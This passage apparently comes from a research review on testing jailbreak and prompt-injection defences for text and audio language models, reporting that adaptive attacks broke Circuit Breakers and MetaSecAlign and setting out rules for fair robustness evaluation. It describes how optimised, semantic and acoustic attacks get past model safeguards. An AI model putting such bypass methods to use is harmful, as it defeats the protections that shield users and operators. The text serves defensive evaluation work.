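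Training on attacks that developers had prepared in advance did no better in the text study. Adaptive attacks succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96 percent of the time when the attacker adapted.

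Nasr and colleagues point out that research on image classifiers followed the same course. Training on a fixed set of perturbations gave little lasting protection. Only training that computed new perturbations as the weights changed made classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kind of attack used in training.

Alexos and colleagues trained their speech models in this second way, which may explain why theirs is the best white-box result in the audio table. But that result covers only small perturbations of the waveform, the kind of attack used in training. RRS and SEA were not designed to withstand an optimised attack. They train on examples prepared in advance, and the text results give some reason to doubt that either would withstand one.

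### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, including the weights, any thresholds and any fixed perturbation. Random numbers drawn afresh for each request can stay secret. Evaluators should also report results for attackers with less access, because an operator whose model is private needs to know what someone can do through the API alone.

The attack budget needs to be the same for every defence and large enough that more effort no longer helps. For repeated tries, success rates after 1, 20, 100 and 600 tries are much more informative than a single rate. For white-box attacks, evaluators should increase the number of optimisation steps until the success rate levels off. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a GPU cluster can break it in a day. An adaptive attack should also succeed at least as often as a fixed one against the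 same defence. If it doesn't, the optimisation has probably failed.

Evaluators should compare defences at the same refusal rate on harmless requests. Otherwise, a defence that refuses many more of them, as SARSteer did in the *AEGIS* comparison, would have an unfair advantage. Most defences have a setting that trades safety for usefulness, such as VoiceShield's threshold or SARSteer's steering strength. Evaluators could adjust this setting until each defence adds, say, five percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless but sensitive requests, then run the attacks. A defensive prompt has no such setting, but evaluators can adjust the other defences to match its refusal rate.

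Defences that alter the audio also need a limit on word error rate, or adding heavy noise would score best. The harmless recordings should include noisy, compressed and accented speech. Otherwise, a defence that only detects unusual sound could pass the test without recognising harm.

Adaptive tests need to cover several models because results vary so much between them. Jin and colleagues ran theirs only on LLaMA-Omni, so the 66 percent figure could overstate or understate ALMGuard's robustness on other models.

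The attacks used to test a defence should include semantic and acoustic ones as well as optimised sounds, and people should devise some of them. Most research groups couldn't run a competition like the one held by Nasr and colleagues, which had more than 500 participants. But developers can spend a few days attacking their own defence and release it in a form that others can easily query.

Human reviewers should also check the attacks scored as successful, as Nasr and colleagues did for all of theirs, because an optimised attack can fool the judge without jailbreaking the model. The number of requests matters most when a defence appears perfect. If an attack succeeds on none of 100 requests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Testing 520 requests with no successes lowers that limit to about 0.6 percent.
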